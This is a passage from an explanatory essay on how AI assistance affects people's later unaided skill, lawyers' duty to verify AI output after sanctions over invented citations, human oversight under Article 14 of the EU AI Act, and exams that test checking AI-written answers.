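The AI group did worse every time. It also skipped more of the final problems, which the researchers interpret as giving up. The AI group skipped 20% in the first experiment and 8% in the third, compared with 11% and 1% for the control group. In the second, the difference was smaller (10% compared with 7%) and could easily be due to chance.

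The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could get those problems right by asking the assistant. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so many weak participants probably stayed in the AI group.

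A trimming bound would remove about 24% of the remaining AI group to match the control group's dropout rate. If everyone removed had solved none of the final problems, the AI group's average would rise from 57% to 75% (57 / 0.76), and the gap would disappear. The published spread of scores suggests that roughly this many people did score zero.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by basing exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI group got its assistant. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 12% and 13%, and the gap fell to 6 points. Among people who had solved every problem on the first test, it was 7 points. The third experiment also began with a test, and the gap was still 11 points after the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. Selection therefore can't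 explain the whole effect, but for fractions, the 6-point gap from the second and largest experiment is a better guide than the 17-point gap from the first.

It is less clear that people lost a skill. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, and many adults are rusty at fractions. People who asked the assistant for the answers missed that practice, so they may have failed to improve rather than become worse. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to try once they no longer had the assistant.

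How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although the groups had scored similarly on the first test.

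The Minnesota trial of 2025 may have found no harm to later unaided work because its law students had to check Gemini's output and could use their memo as notes later, whereas Liu's participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The two results are compatible if AI harms later unaided work mainly when it replaces the effort of working something out. But neither experiment lasted longer than an afternoon. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy suggesting that physicians who repeatedly defer to AI become worse at diagnosis without it. Liu and colleagues note that this evidence is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

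### Lawyers' duty to verify

Professional rules generally make the person who uses AI responsible for checking its output. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how its existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what their tools can and can't do. They must also verify the output, and how much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. They remain responsible for what they tell a court.

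Courts have punished lawyers who did not check what AI wrote for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Some later sanctions have been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because fines did not seem to be deterring others.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows that an AI error can get past lawyers at two firms and reach a court. One lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline with false citations and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The retired judge handling the dispute for the court wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him, but when he looked up the decisions, he found that some didn't exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

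Catching invented cases takes diligence but no unusual ability, since anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes whether a decision exists. It is much harder to notice that a real decision doesn't support the argument, or that the memo has left out the best defence. The duty to verify assumes that lawyers can notice such problems, but the experiments give reason to doubt this, especially for lawyers outside their own field.

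The opinion also allows some checking by sample. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a few contracts by comparing its summaries with the originals may not need to reread every contract in a large set. This is a sensible way to save time, but a small sample is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If a tool makes a serious mistake in one contract out of ten, a random sample of 30 will contain no serious mistakes about 4% of the time. The check also depends on how well the reader spots mistakes in the sample.

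### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also specifically requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include grading exams and helping judges research and interpret the law, but usually not a student's or lawyer's ordinary use of a chatbot for drafting.

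Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU then moved to postpone it until December 2027 for listed uses such as exam grading, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 relies more on people's ability to check output than the lawyers' rules do, because oversight is meant to reduce the risks of the system itself. Awareness of automation bias is not enough, since the trained physicians in Pakistan and the freelancers, who knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, still accepted many errors. A better test of whether a system meets the requirement would be to plant errors in its output and count how many the overseers catch.

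### Exams for people who will have to check AI

Examining bodies mostly respond to AI by keeping it out of exams. The accounting body ACCA announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating had become too hard to prevent, and candidates now generally have to sit its exams at a test centre. Candidates can't use a chatbot in US bar exams either.

Such exams certify that a candidate can solve problems alone, which a good checker probably needs to be able to do. They don't test whether the candidate can check AI output. The radiologists' results suggest that knowledge helps with checking but isn't enough.

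A professional exam could test checking by giving candidates several AI-written answers, some with planted errors, and asking them to find and correct the mistakes. The other answers should be entirely correct, and candidates should lose points for "correcting" them, because distrusting every answer is no more useful than accepting them all.
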